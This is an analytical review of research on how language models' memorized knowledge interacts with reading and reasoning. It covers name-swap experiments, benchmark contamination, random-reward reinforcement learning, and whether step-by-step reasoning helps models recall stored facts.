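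Jiang and Ferraro first tried to separate two kinds of memory with instructions. Three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3, read dialogue with the speakers' names removed and had to identify who was talking. The researchers told them either to recall the names directly without reasoning or to use relationships, events and personality traits. Accuracy with the first prompt was almost the same as with no special instructions, while the second prompt lowered it by about 10%. Jiang and Ferraro infer that the models normally rely on verbatim recall. The evidence is weak, because an instruction can't guarantee which kind of memory a model uses, and the second prompt may have been less helpful.

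In their stronger test, they replaced the characters' names with names from another culture, so that Sheldon and Amy, for example, became Jie Zhang and Xiaoling Wang. In a separate check on 200 passages from 40 works, the models had more trouble identifying the source with these names than with masked names or other English names. They then ran six tasks with the original names, with the new names, and with the new names plus the prompt about relationships and traits. The table gives the three scores in that order. The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for references, criminal roles and summaries, which use other measures on a scale of 0 to 100.

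| Task | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the speaker | 78.2 → 32.0 → 31.5 | 61.4 → 31.9 → 27.8 | 60.8 → 29.7 → 26.7 |
| Work out whom a word refers to | 58.3 → 49.6 → 47.5 | 56.7 → 48.3 → 48.1 | 47.4 → 34.6 → 32.3 |
| Answer questions about *Friends* | 44.3 → 38.6 → 38.6 | 45.7 → 42.9 → 44.3 | 42.8 → 39.4 → 34.3 |
| Summarize an episode | 37.5 → 28.7 → 23.1 | 40.1 → 25.9 → 21.3 | 35.6 → 19.3 → 17.1 |
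| Find who plays which part in a crime | 50.1 → 32.9 → 31.7 | 48.3 → 34.7 → 32.7 | 45.1 → 29.8 → 23.7 |
| Judge a character's personality | 56.0 → 52.0 → 54.0 | 62.0 → 46.0 → 44.0 | 44.0 → 40.0 → 38.0 |

Every score fell when the names changed. GPT-4o's score on identifying speakers fell the most, by 46.2 points (the abstract gives 45.2). Scores on questions about *Friends* fell by only 3 to 6 points, perhaps because the dialogue usually contains the answer.

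The new names didn't make the tasks harder for people. In a small check with three graduate students, accuracy changed by at most 2.2 points, and the students judged no item unsolvable. But two of the three had never seen the series, so they couldn't have relied on memories of the characters even with the original names.

Changing the characters' names took away more than verbatim recall. Someone who knows that Sheldon is a pedantic physicist can use that knowledge to recognize his lines, which is a legitimate way to understand a scene. When he is renamed Jie Zhang, the model can't use that knowledge. Jiang and Ferraro supplied short character descriptions for the speaker task, but these made little difference. The drop therefore shows how much the models depended on recognizing the story, but it doesn't separate recitation from useful background knowledge.

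Jiang and Ferraro also conclude that suitable prompting partly restores performance when recall is restricted, but their figures don't support this. With the names changed, the prompt about relationships and traits lowered 15 of the 18 scores, left one unchanged and raised two, by 2.0 and 1.4 points.

### Memorized descriptions and questions about roles

Researchers can control what a model has memorized by training it on invented material. Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization ≠ Understanding*, wrote 500 fictional facts, each involving at least three roles. In one, a film director named Paxton presents a new movie concept to the producer Helen and the actor Blake. They fine-tuned ten models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on ten descriptions of each fact. Each model received the beginning of a description, up to the first verb, and learned to produce the rest.

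The test had 1,581 sentences to complete. One mentions the movie concept, Helen and Blake, and leaves out the director's name. The description wasn't in the prompt, so the models had to use what they had memorized. The table shows the percentage of exact answers for three of the models. For the last column, the researchers added 30% of the test sentences to the training data so that the models could learn the format, then tested them on the other 70%.

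| Model | Completing memorized descriptions | Questions about roles | Questions about roles, after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 77 | 10 | 16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 | 24 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 87 | 20 | 25 |

Further training kept improving the models' recall of the descriptions but hardly improved their answers to the questions. Ma and colleagues conclude that the models rely on surface memorization and don't understand who does what in a scene.

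The scores exaggerate the failure somewhat. The models often added irrelevant text, which an exact-match score counts as wrong, and the researchers sampled tokens at random according to their probabilities instead of always choosing the most probable one. The training format may also have caused some of the errors. In the Paxton example, the director's name is in the half the model receives, so the model learns to continue from "Paxton" but not to produce it, which resembles the reversal curse. Ma and colleagues reply that their descriptions didn't follow a fixed order, so reversal is unlikely to explain all of the errors.

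They also looked for the roles inside the models. They gave a simple classifier the activations for a role and a name from the same text and had it decide whether the two belonged together. It did poorly at every depth they tested. But this classifier adds a score for the role to a score for the name, so it can't represent a match between them. For example, its scores for the correct pairings, "director" with "Paxton" and "producer" with "Helen", must add up to the same total as its scores for the two wrong pairings. The researchers report that more flexible classifiers led to the same conclusion, which is better evidence.

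The experiment shows that having memorized a passage is a poor substitute for having it in the prompt. It provides little evidence about reading, because the description was never in the models' prompt. Berglund and colleagues' models could easily reverse a fact in the prompt that they couldn't reverse from memory, and the same may be true of roles.

### A small model that answers from the passage

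If stored facts interfere with reading, a model could learn to ignore them. In *OCC-RAG*, Savkin, Goncharov and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to do this, starting from Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters that had already been through ordinary pretraining. OCC stands for "Optimal Cognitive Core", which is close to Karpathy's name for a model with few facts, but the researchers didn't remove any facts from their models.

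The training data consisted of about 3.25 million questions that a larger model wrote, mostly from single Wikipedia paragraphs. The paragraph with the answer was mixed with similar ones that lacked it. About 430,000 of the questions required combining facts, and 43,000 had no answer in the text. For each question, the model being trained learned to write a fixed series of steps: what the question asks, which sources matter, how their facts fit together, whether the question can be answered, and the answer.

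One test, ConFiQA, uses passages with false facts and counts an answer as correct if it follows the passage. Others require combining facts from several passages (HotpotQA and MuSiQue) or recognizing that the passages don't contain the answer. The table shows results as percentages. The Qwen3 models reason in writing before they answer.

| Model | ConFiQA, accuracy | ConFiQA, memorization ratio | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Recognizing missing answers |
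|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 70.4 | 8.3 | 60.9 | 30.7 | 82.8 |
| OCC-RAG 1.7B | 81.4 | 5.0 | 60.9 | 38.2 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 78.3 | 7.4 | 72.2 | 45.6 | 91.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 75.8 | 8.5 | 71.4 | 49.3 | 87.0 |

On ConFiQA, OCC-RAG beat every model in the comparison, including ones almost 20 times its size. Ignoring memory explains only a small part of that. The memorization ratio is the same as Longpre and colleagues', so

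remembered answers = accuracy × ratio ÷ (1 − ratio)

This gives about 6.4% for Qwen3 1.7B and 4.3% for OCC-RAG. So about 2 points of the 11-point improvement came from giving the remembered answer less often, and the other 9 came from making fewer other mistakes. These figures are approximate because the published scores are averages over three parts of the test. By 2026, stored facts were evidently a minor cause of reading errors on this test, even in small models without special training.

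The MuSiQue result may partly reflect familiarity, because Savkin and colleagues built their multi-hop questions from paragraphs in MuSiQue's training set. On HotpotQA, OCC-RAG only matched the ordinary model of its size. The larger models were still well ahead on both tests, so learning to stick to the passage didn't make up for being smaller.

### When memory makes a model a better reader

A model that always follows the passage will repeat any errors in it. In an example from the OCC-RAG paper, a passage about Charles de Gaulle ends by claiming that he became the first US president in 2022. When asked who the first US president was, OCC-RAG 1.7B and Llama 3.3 70B both named de Gaulle. The older Llama 3 8B answered George Washington, which is correct but contradicts the passage.

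Several of the conflict experiments show that memory can help a model reject an implausible passage. Longpre and colleagues also replaced answers with ones of the wrong type, so that the United Nations, rather than Saint Peter, guards the gates of heaven. When they replaced a number or date with a name, T5 kept its original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions. Similarly, when GPT-5.2 was supposed to use its own knowledge, it resisted absurd passages much better than plausible ones.

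Memory can also help a model choose between sources that disagree. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026) tested multilingual models with conflicting evidence. They were most accurate on questions they could already answer correctly from memory in both languages, and least accurate on those they got wrong from memory in both. Some of that gap may exist because questions a model can answer in two languages tend to be easier. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found signs of the same benefit in models that mostly copy their answers from passages. These models still seemed to use stored knowledge to choose the more reasonable candidate answer.

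These experiments test whether a model can use its memory to correct a passage or choose between passages, but readers also use background knowledge to fill in what a passage leaves out. If a passage says that a woman took the train from Paris to London, most readers can infer that she crossed under the English Channel. OCC-RAG learned to call a question unanswerable when the text lacks the answer, so it might refuse to say whether she did. The larger models' lead on HotpotQA could come partly from such knowledge, since its passages describe real people and places. It could equally come from better reasoning or from having memorized the answers, and the scores can't separate the three.

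## Leaked test questions and scores that look like reasoning

As with reading tests, a model may answer a math question correctly because it has memorized the answer. The best-known math benchmarks have been on the internet for years, often with worked solutions, and developers train models on much of the internet. This contamination can raise a model's score without making it better at new problems.

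### How leaks raise scores

Suppose a model can solve half of all new problems of a certain kind, and has also memorized the answers to a random fifth of a test. If it recalls those answers every time,

score = c + (1 − c) × a

where c is the memorized share of the test and a is the model's accuracy on new problems. The score is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%, so the leak adds 10 points. It adds more for a weaker model. One that can solve only 10% of new problems would score 28%, which makes it look closer to the stronger model than it is.

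Outsiders can rarely search a company's training data, so they look for indirect signs of a leak. They can show a model the first part of a test question and check whether it reproduces the rest word for word. They can also write new questions of the same difficulty and compare the scores, or run a perturbation test on the old questions.

### Completing questions from their first words

In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Mingqi Wu, Zhihao Zhang and colleagues gave truncated questions to Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. (Xia and colleagues' 2026 paper with the same main title is a different study.) One question came from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question, which asks for how many n the number 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7. The opening words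 give no hint of 2²⁴. Llama 3.1 8B continued with a different question, about divisors.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had extra math training, and Llama 3.1 8B. In the first three columns of figures, the models were given only the first 60% of each question. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Qwen completes the question exactly | Llama completes it exactly | Qwen answers correctly | Qwen answers correctly, full question |
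|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 | 53.6 | 72.2 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 0 | 43.4 | 53.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| MinervaMath | 0.4 | 0 | 2.9 | 14.7 |

On AIME 2024, Qwen got four of the 30 problems right whether it saw all of each question or only 40%. It couldn't complete any question from the 2025 competition, which was held after the model's release. This is strong evidence that the older tests had leaked into its training data.

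Llama's answers are less useful for comparison because this version solved only 1.6% of the MATH-500 problems even with the full questions. The version trained to follow instructions solved 43.6% of the full questions and 15.0% of those cut off at 60%. So either some answers can be guessed from part of a question, or some of MATH-500 leaked into Llama's training data too.

Testing whether a model can complete truncated questions can also miss a leak. The base version of Qwen3-14B completed 43.6% of the MATH-500 questions, but the chat version completed only 7.4%. Chat training probably changed how the model responds to half a question more than it changed what the model had stored.

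### Why random rewards seemed to help

The leak could explain a strange result. Reinforcement learning normally rewards correct answers, but in *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave out rewards at random. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models often gained nothing. Shao and colleagues pointed to Qwen's tendency to write its reasoning as computer code without running it. The share of answers written this way rose from 65% to over 90%.

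Mingqi Wu and colleagues found that much of the gain could come from the model adapting to the prompt format. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with the official chat format and 72.2% without it. That 21.6-point gap is almost exactly the gain Shao and colleagues reported from random rewards.

They also argued that random rewards strengthen memorized answers because of clipping, a rule meant to limit how far each training step can change a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% of the starting probability in either direction. For a token that starts at 50%, the range is 40% to 60%, and on average the rule pushes the probability back if it leaves that range. For a token that starts at 85%, the range is 68% to 102%. The rule can push this token's probability up if it falls below 68%, but never down, because a probability can't exceed 100%. Tokens that are already very probable,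 such as those in a memorized answer, should therefore become more probable even if the rewards are random.

To test the leak explanation, the researchers generated new arithmetic problems that take 5 or 10 steps and mix whole numbers, fractions, squares and cubes. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily when trained with accurate rewards and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the original model. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought little or no reliable improvement. The researchers concluded that leaked questions were the main cause of the gains on MATH-500.

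The arithmetic experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because long calculations with decimal answers differ from MATH-500 in other ways besides being new. Haoze Wu, Cheng Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, argued that random rewards help whenever a model is already good at a task, leaked or not. They trained models on math problems for the math tests and on logic puzzles for Operation and Puzzle, two parts of KOR-Bench, a reasoning benchmark designed to need little outside knowledge. Neither Qwen nor Llama could complete a single truncated question from these two parts. The table shows accuracy before and after training with three kinds of reward.

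| Model and test | Before | Random rewards | Rewards for format only | Rewards for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 57.5 | 55.3 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2 | 53.6 | 37.2 | 82.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Puzzle | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 26.8 | 31.5 | 38.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Operation | 60.4 | 69.2 | 68.8 | 76.0 |

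Training with random rewards nearly doubled Qwen's score on Operation, with no sign that the test questions had leaked. But learning the right format could explain almost all of Llama's gain on Operation and most of Qwen's gain on MATH-500.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that random rewards can work without a leak. The researchers used random rewards to train a partly finished version of OLMo 2 7B on prompts that contained no real questions, only an instruction to solve a math problem followed by random tokens. The model started at 20.5% on newly generated word problems, and the best of 32 training runs reached 68.5%. When the prompts contained only random tokens, scores never rose above 23%. The training prompts gave the model no problems to recall answers to, so the instruction must have helped bring out an ability the model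 already had.

A typical run would have gained much less than the best one. In a related experiment, Mao and colleagues trained a similar version of the model 16 times on each of two sets of responses. On the first set, the best run went from 13.5% to 80%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. On the second, the best run went from 13.5% to 57%, and the average gain was 13.7 points. Picking a good run also requires knowing the right answers.

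In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute the role of clipping. They calculated that in a typical setup its effect was at most about a seventeenth of the ordinary training signal, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved under random rewards with clipping turned off. A Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions also improved, from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500, before its training became unstable. Chen and colleagues count this as evidence against the leak explanation, but also say the models that the Llama model came from show signs of contamination on the same test.

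*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in reward signals, treats the cause of Qwen's gains from random rewards as an open question, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. Leaked answers probably explain some of the gains on MATH-500, but random rewards can also improve a model's formatting and bring out skills it already has.

### Layers that matter for leaked questions

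In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Lecheng Yan, Ruizhe Li and colleagues looked for the parts of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that retrieve leaked answers. They compared the original model with a version trained on misleading rewards, and treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before this training and right afterwards. They then copied activations from the trained model into the original, and the results suggested that retrieval begins in the MLP blocks of layers 18 to 20, out of 28. Layers 21 and 22 seemed to adapt the rest of the network to the retrieved answer.

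The researchers then reset some of the trained model's MLP blocks to their original weights. The table shows percentage accuracy on the leaked questions.

| Version of the model | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on misleading rewards | 98 | 88 |
| Layers 18–20 reset | 86 | 72 |
| Layers 21–22 reset | 92 | 78 |
| Everything reset except layers 21–22 | 80 | 32 |
| Original model | 78 | 50 |

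Resetting layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500 and 16 of the 38 gained on MinervaMath, so these layers matter but don't hold all of the leaked answers. They also aren't enough by themselves. When the researchers kept the trained weights only in layers 18 to 22, the model scored 46% on MinervaMath, below the original model. The original model solved 78% of the leaked MATH-500 questions in this test, which is odd because the researchers had selected questions it got wrong. The prompts or sampling may have differed between the selection and this test.

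Resetting layers hardly affected questions that the model had solved both before and after training. These questions should be affected least whether or not any answers had leaked, because resetting layers makes the trained model more like the original, which had already solved them.

A fairer comparison is with LiveMathBench, whose truncated questions Qwen couldn't complete. Accuracy on the LiveMathBench questions that went from wrong to right stayed at 70% in every version. But there must have been few of these, because the trained model solved only 21% of the test's 100 questions. Resets also hurt accuracy more on the LiveMathBench questions that the model had always solved, the reverse of the pattern on the leaked tests. And MinervaMath is a doubtful choice of leaked test, since Qwen could complete almost none of its truncated questions.

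Yan and colleagues also tried a more selective edit. They halved the activity of 50 neurons in layer 19 only when a classifier detected signs of a leak in that layer. The classifier flagged 79 of 128 MATH-500 questions that had gone from wrong to right, and the edit made the model fail 19 of the 128. It flagged no questions from AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, so the scores on those tests couldn't change. This shows that the classifier can tell the tests apart, but it doesn't show that the neurons are useless for solving new problems.

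The researchers limit their claim to Qwen2.5 models that show clear signs of a leak. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version, resetting layers 18 to 20 cut the number of correct answers on 38 leaked questions from 15 (39.5%) to one (2.6%). Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B showed no similar pattern, and the results for Qwen3-8B were mixed.

### New questions and changed numbers

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GSM8K problems had leaked into models' training data. It compared scores on GSM8K with scores on GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote in the same style. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time did about equally well on both sets. The new problems were no harder for people, who solved an average of 4.4 of them in 15 minutes, compared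 with 4.1 of the originals. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorized it.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and made 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Of 25 models, 21 did better on the original problems than they typically did on the new versions. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. For GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, the overall drop was negligible.

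Adding an irrelevant detail to a problem lowered scores far more, by up to 65%. This is a weakness, but it isn't evidence of leaked answers, because a model could make the same mistake if it had learned that every number in a school math problem matters.

The models in both studies are now obsolete. Ye and colleagues found that the newer OLMo 2 32B scored only a few points higher on the official GSM8K test problems than on newer ones in the same style. School math is now too easy to test the leading models. Competitions with new problems every year are a better check. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) notes that reasoning models have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

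A model that answers correctly before writing any reasoning may have memorized the answer or calculated it internally. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, cut off the written reasoning of Qwen2.5 models trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. With no written steps, the 32-billion-parameter model still solved about 20% of a set of GSM8K problems in languages such as English, French and Chinese. Liu and colleagues found signs of both recall and internal calculation. On the much harder AIME problems, early correct answers largely disappeared.

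### Misleading scores and weaker reasoning

People who warn about contamination sometimes conflate the claim that memorized answers mislead anyone who relies on the scores with the claim that memorizing those answers makes a model worse at reasoning about other questions.

On MATH-500 alone, random rewards seemed to teach mathematics almost as well as accurate ones. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025.

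There is little evidence for the second claim. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, did 6% worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K but still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which is over 25 times its size. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model in the study with no sign of a leak. Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral removed test questions from only its largest model's training data. They think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems even if it has also seen the test.

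These comparisons don't show how the same models would have done without the leak. Zhang and Emami's experiment comes closer because they varied only the pressure to memorize benchmark questions. Accuracy on unseen questions hardly changed. *Finding Memo* reports a similar result for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on math problems about named people. Training on problems that reused the same names brought minimal gains on problems with new names, while training on varied names brought the largest gain, 4.8%.

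A leaked test is also too small to take up much of a model's capacity. If 500 questions and their solutions average 300 tokens each, a thousand copies of the test come to 150 million tokens. That is about 0.0004% of the largest Qwen training sets, which have 36 trillion tokens. In Hernandez and colleagues' main experiment, which found harm to a general ability, repeated text made up 10% of training.

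Training on bad rewards can damage reasoning, but this effect is separate from test leakage. After Haoze Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama on logic puzzles with random rewards, Qwen's score on BIG-Bench Hard fell from 45.2% to 32.7% and Llama's fell from 38.6% to 32.1%. The researchers found no sign that the test had leaked into either model's training data.

### Problems with no known solution

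However many benchmark answers a model has memorized, it can't solve an open problem by reciting the solution, because nobody has written one. Quanta Magazine reports that a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single attempt in May 2026. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) in the newsletter Understanding AI. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

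Such results don't show how much memorized mathematics contributed. Claude's training data presumably included much of what mathematicians had published about the Riemann hypothesis, along with many theorems and proof techniques from other areas. A computer check confirms that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones, but it can't show whether the model recalled that step, adapted it from a known argument or worked it out. To measure how much memorization helped, researchers would have to give the same problem to a model that reasons equally well but has memorized less mathematics.

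## Using step-by-step reasoning to recall stored facts

The experiments so far test how stored text and facts affect reasoning, but reasoning can also affect recall. A model that can't produce a fact immediately can often produce it after writing out some reasoning, even when the question, such as where a band played its first show, has no steps to work out.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues at Google Research and Israel's Technion measured how often this happens. An empty shelf is a fact the model never stored, and a lost key is one it stored but can't retrieve. An ordinary quiz can't distinguish them because the model gives a wrong answer either way.

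### Testing one fact in ten ways

The researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and used a language model to write ten questions about each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped form the Scottish band Love and Money. To test whether a model had stored this fact, they gave it the Wikipedia text up to Paterson's name and had it continue. They also gave it the same text and asked for the bassist's name. The model had to do both without reasoning.

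Four more questions come without the text. Two ask, in different wordings, who the bassist was. The other two reverse the fact and ask which band Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these four.

Each model answered every question eight times, and its score was

score = correct answers ÷ (correct answers + incorrect answers)

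A model passes a question if it scores above 50%. A fact counts as stored if the model passes at least one of the two tests with the Wikipedia text. It counts as known if the model passes all four questions without the text. The researchers asked these four questions with reasoning off and again with it on, which sorts the facts into five groups. The table shows the percentage of facts in each group for five of the 13 models.

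| Model | Stored, recalled directly | Stored, recalled only with reasoning | Stored, never recalled | Not stored, but answered with reasoning | Not stored or known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 1.0 | 6.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 0.5 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 85.2 |

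GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, and GPT-5.2 had stored 92%. But Gemini 3 Pro couldn't directly recall 26% of the facts even though it had stored them, and for GPT-5 the figure was 34%. Reasoning let Gemini 3 Pro recall 58% of these facts and GPT-5 recall 64%. Across all the models trained to reason, it recovered 40 to 65%.

Reasoning recovered at most about 20% of the facts that these models hadn't stored. This suggests that reasoning mostly helps models recall facts they have already stored, although the GPT-5 result is based on only about 100 unstored facts.

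### How large is the recall problem?

The study uses a stricter standard for recall than for storage, which makes the gap between them look larger. A model counts as having stored a fact if it passes either of two tests, but it must answer all four recall questions correctly to count as knowing the fact. By this standard, GPT-5 directly recalled about 65% of its stored facts. The figure would be 83% if only the two unreversed questions counted.

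The storage test may also be too easy. A strong model might guess the next name from the Wikipedia text, which averages about 116 words, although the researchers chose answers they judged hard to guess. A better check would use passages newer than the models' training data, as Cooper and colleagues recommend for any claim of memorization.

Calderon and colleagues also conclude that making a model larger helps it store more facts but doesn't necessarily improve recall. In their study, however, Gemma 3 27B directly recalled 47% of the facts it had stored, while Gemma 3 1B recalled 6%. The larger model had more unrecalled facts in total only because it had stored over five times as many. These figures also conflict with Calderon's stronger claim, in the VentureBeat article *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts* (Dickson, 2026), that neither a larger model nor more data helps if the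 facts are already stored.

### Rare facts and reversed questions

The researchers ranked their Wikipedia pages by page views and compared facts from the most-viewed fifth (popular facts) with facts from the least-viewed fifth (rare facts). Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it had stored, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones without reasoning. Reasoning raised recall by 20 percentage points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

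Reversed questions were harder too, consistent with the reversal curse. GPT-5 directly recalled 83% of its stored facts when asked in the original order and 74% in reverse. With reasoning, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2.

On multiple-choice questions, the reversed versions were no harder, and nine of the 13 models did better on them. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have stored the link in both directions but can't always retrieve it in reverse. A simpler explanation is that once the options include "Love and Money", a model can recall that band's bassist, which is the direction in which it learned the fact. Reasoning may help in the same way, by letting the model name some bands and check each one. These results could both occur without a stored link from Paterson back to the band.

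### Extra computation and related facts

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, looked for the reason that reasoning helps on questions like these. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B on 2,000 factual questions, most of which ask for a single fact. For each question they drew up to 100 answers and measured the chance that at least one was right. If each attempt has a probability p of being right,

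chance of at least one right answer in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An answer with a 1% chance per attempt has a 63% chance of turning up at least once in 100 attempts. This measure therefore detects facts that a model rarely recalls, but it also counts lucky guesses as successes. Reasoning raised this score for every model on both sets of questions, and nearly doubled it in some cases. It also raised accuracy on a single attempt.

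One possible explanation is that a model does a fixed amount of work per token, so writing more tokens before the answer gives it more computation to process the question. To test this, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Single-attempt accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the length mattered. On the first set, results improved with more filler up to about 2,000 tokens, then got worse.

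With its own reasoning, the model scored about 28% and 57% on nearly the same questions, so filler accounts for most of the improvement when the model has a single attempt. Real reasoning had a clearer advantage when the model had many attempts.

The second explanation is that recalling related facts helps the model recall the right one, much as thinking about a school might bring back a teacher's name. The researchers extracted the facts from the model's reasoning and removed any that gave away the answer. They then switched reasoning off and put the remaining facts in the prompt. The model did considerably better with these facts than with meaningless text of the same length. A stricter version, which removed every fact that mentioned the answer, gave a smaller but still clear improvement.

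### Finding the tenth king of Nepal

One of the questions was to name the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly answered "Jitari Malla". With reasoning, it listed the kings in order, with Prithvi Bir Bikram Shah seventh, Tribhuvan eighth and Mahendra ninth, which led it to the correct answer, Birendra.

The researchers then deleted the statement that Birendra was the tenth king, switched reasoning off and gave the model the other facts. The model again answered "Birendra". When they replaced those facts with filler of the same length, it named the seventh king, so in this case the related facts helped and extra computation alone did not.

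A likely reason is that few texts call Birendra the tenth king, while many mention him as Mahendra's son and successor. Listing the kings in order lets the model use the stronger association. But counting through a list is a simple procedure, so this question does involve some steps.

### When the intermediate facts are false

False facts that a model recalls while reasoning can also lead it to a wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in 100 reasoning attempts per question. On the first set of questions, 41.4% of attempts with only true facts ended in the right answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On the second set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

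Much of this gap probably exists because hard questions lead to both false facts and wrong answers. When the researchers compared attempts at the same question, those with false facts still did worse, but by much less. They also simulated keeping only certain attempts, giving each question equal weight. Accuracy on the two sets was 30.2% and 58.4% when they kept attempts that stated facts, and 31.3% and 59.8% when they kept only those whose facts were all true. False facts seem to do some harm, but far less than one would infer from the raw percentages.

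### Longer reasoning soon stops helping

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that switching reasoning on raised the TriviaQA score of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b from 45.2% to 60.1%. A model with 1.5 billion parameters gained less than a point, perhaps because it had stored too few of the facts. Reinforcement learning on trivia questions then raised the larger model's score to 70.0%. Its reasoning grew only slightly longer, but it often reached the right answer sooner.

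Making the reasoning longer is much less useful. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) varied its length in 14 models and found no consistent gain in accuracy for most of them. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote over eight times as much with almost no change in accuracy. Longer reasoning sometimes made models guess more often. On one test, the share of questions that gpt-oss-20b answered wrongly rose by 25 percentage points, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had previously declined to answer. In one case, its reasoning went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005" without any new evidence, and the answer was wrong.

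They also argue that no amount of reasoning can supply an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, if the weights lack it, because the model can't derive it from anything else. This fits Calderon's results, in which reasoning mostly recovered facts the models had already stored.

### Recognizing a fact and producing it

Models can often confirm a fact that they can't produce. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied how this gap develops by teaching 150 invented facts to eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One fact was that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The models learned to judge whether a proposed cure was right before they could name the cure.

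When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to recognize them declined more slowly. When the researchers replaced a fact with a new version, the models gave only the new answer when asked, but accepted both the old and new answers as correct.

The gap is harder to measure in commercial models because guessing helps with recognition. A model that knows a share k of the facts and guesses on the rest will score

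recognition score = k + (1 − k) × 0.5

Davidson and colleagues tested models on stock index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. GPT 5.4 produced 45% of the answers and scored 73% on recognition. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 65% and scored 83%. The formula predicts recognition scores of 72.5% and 82.5%, so guessing alone could explain the average gap between production and recognition in both models.

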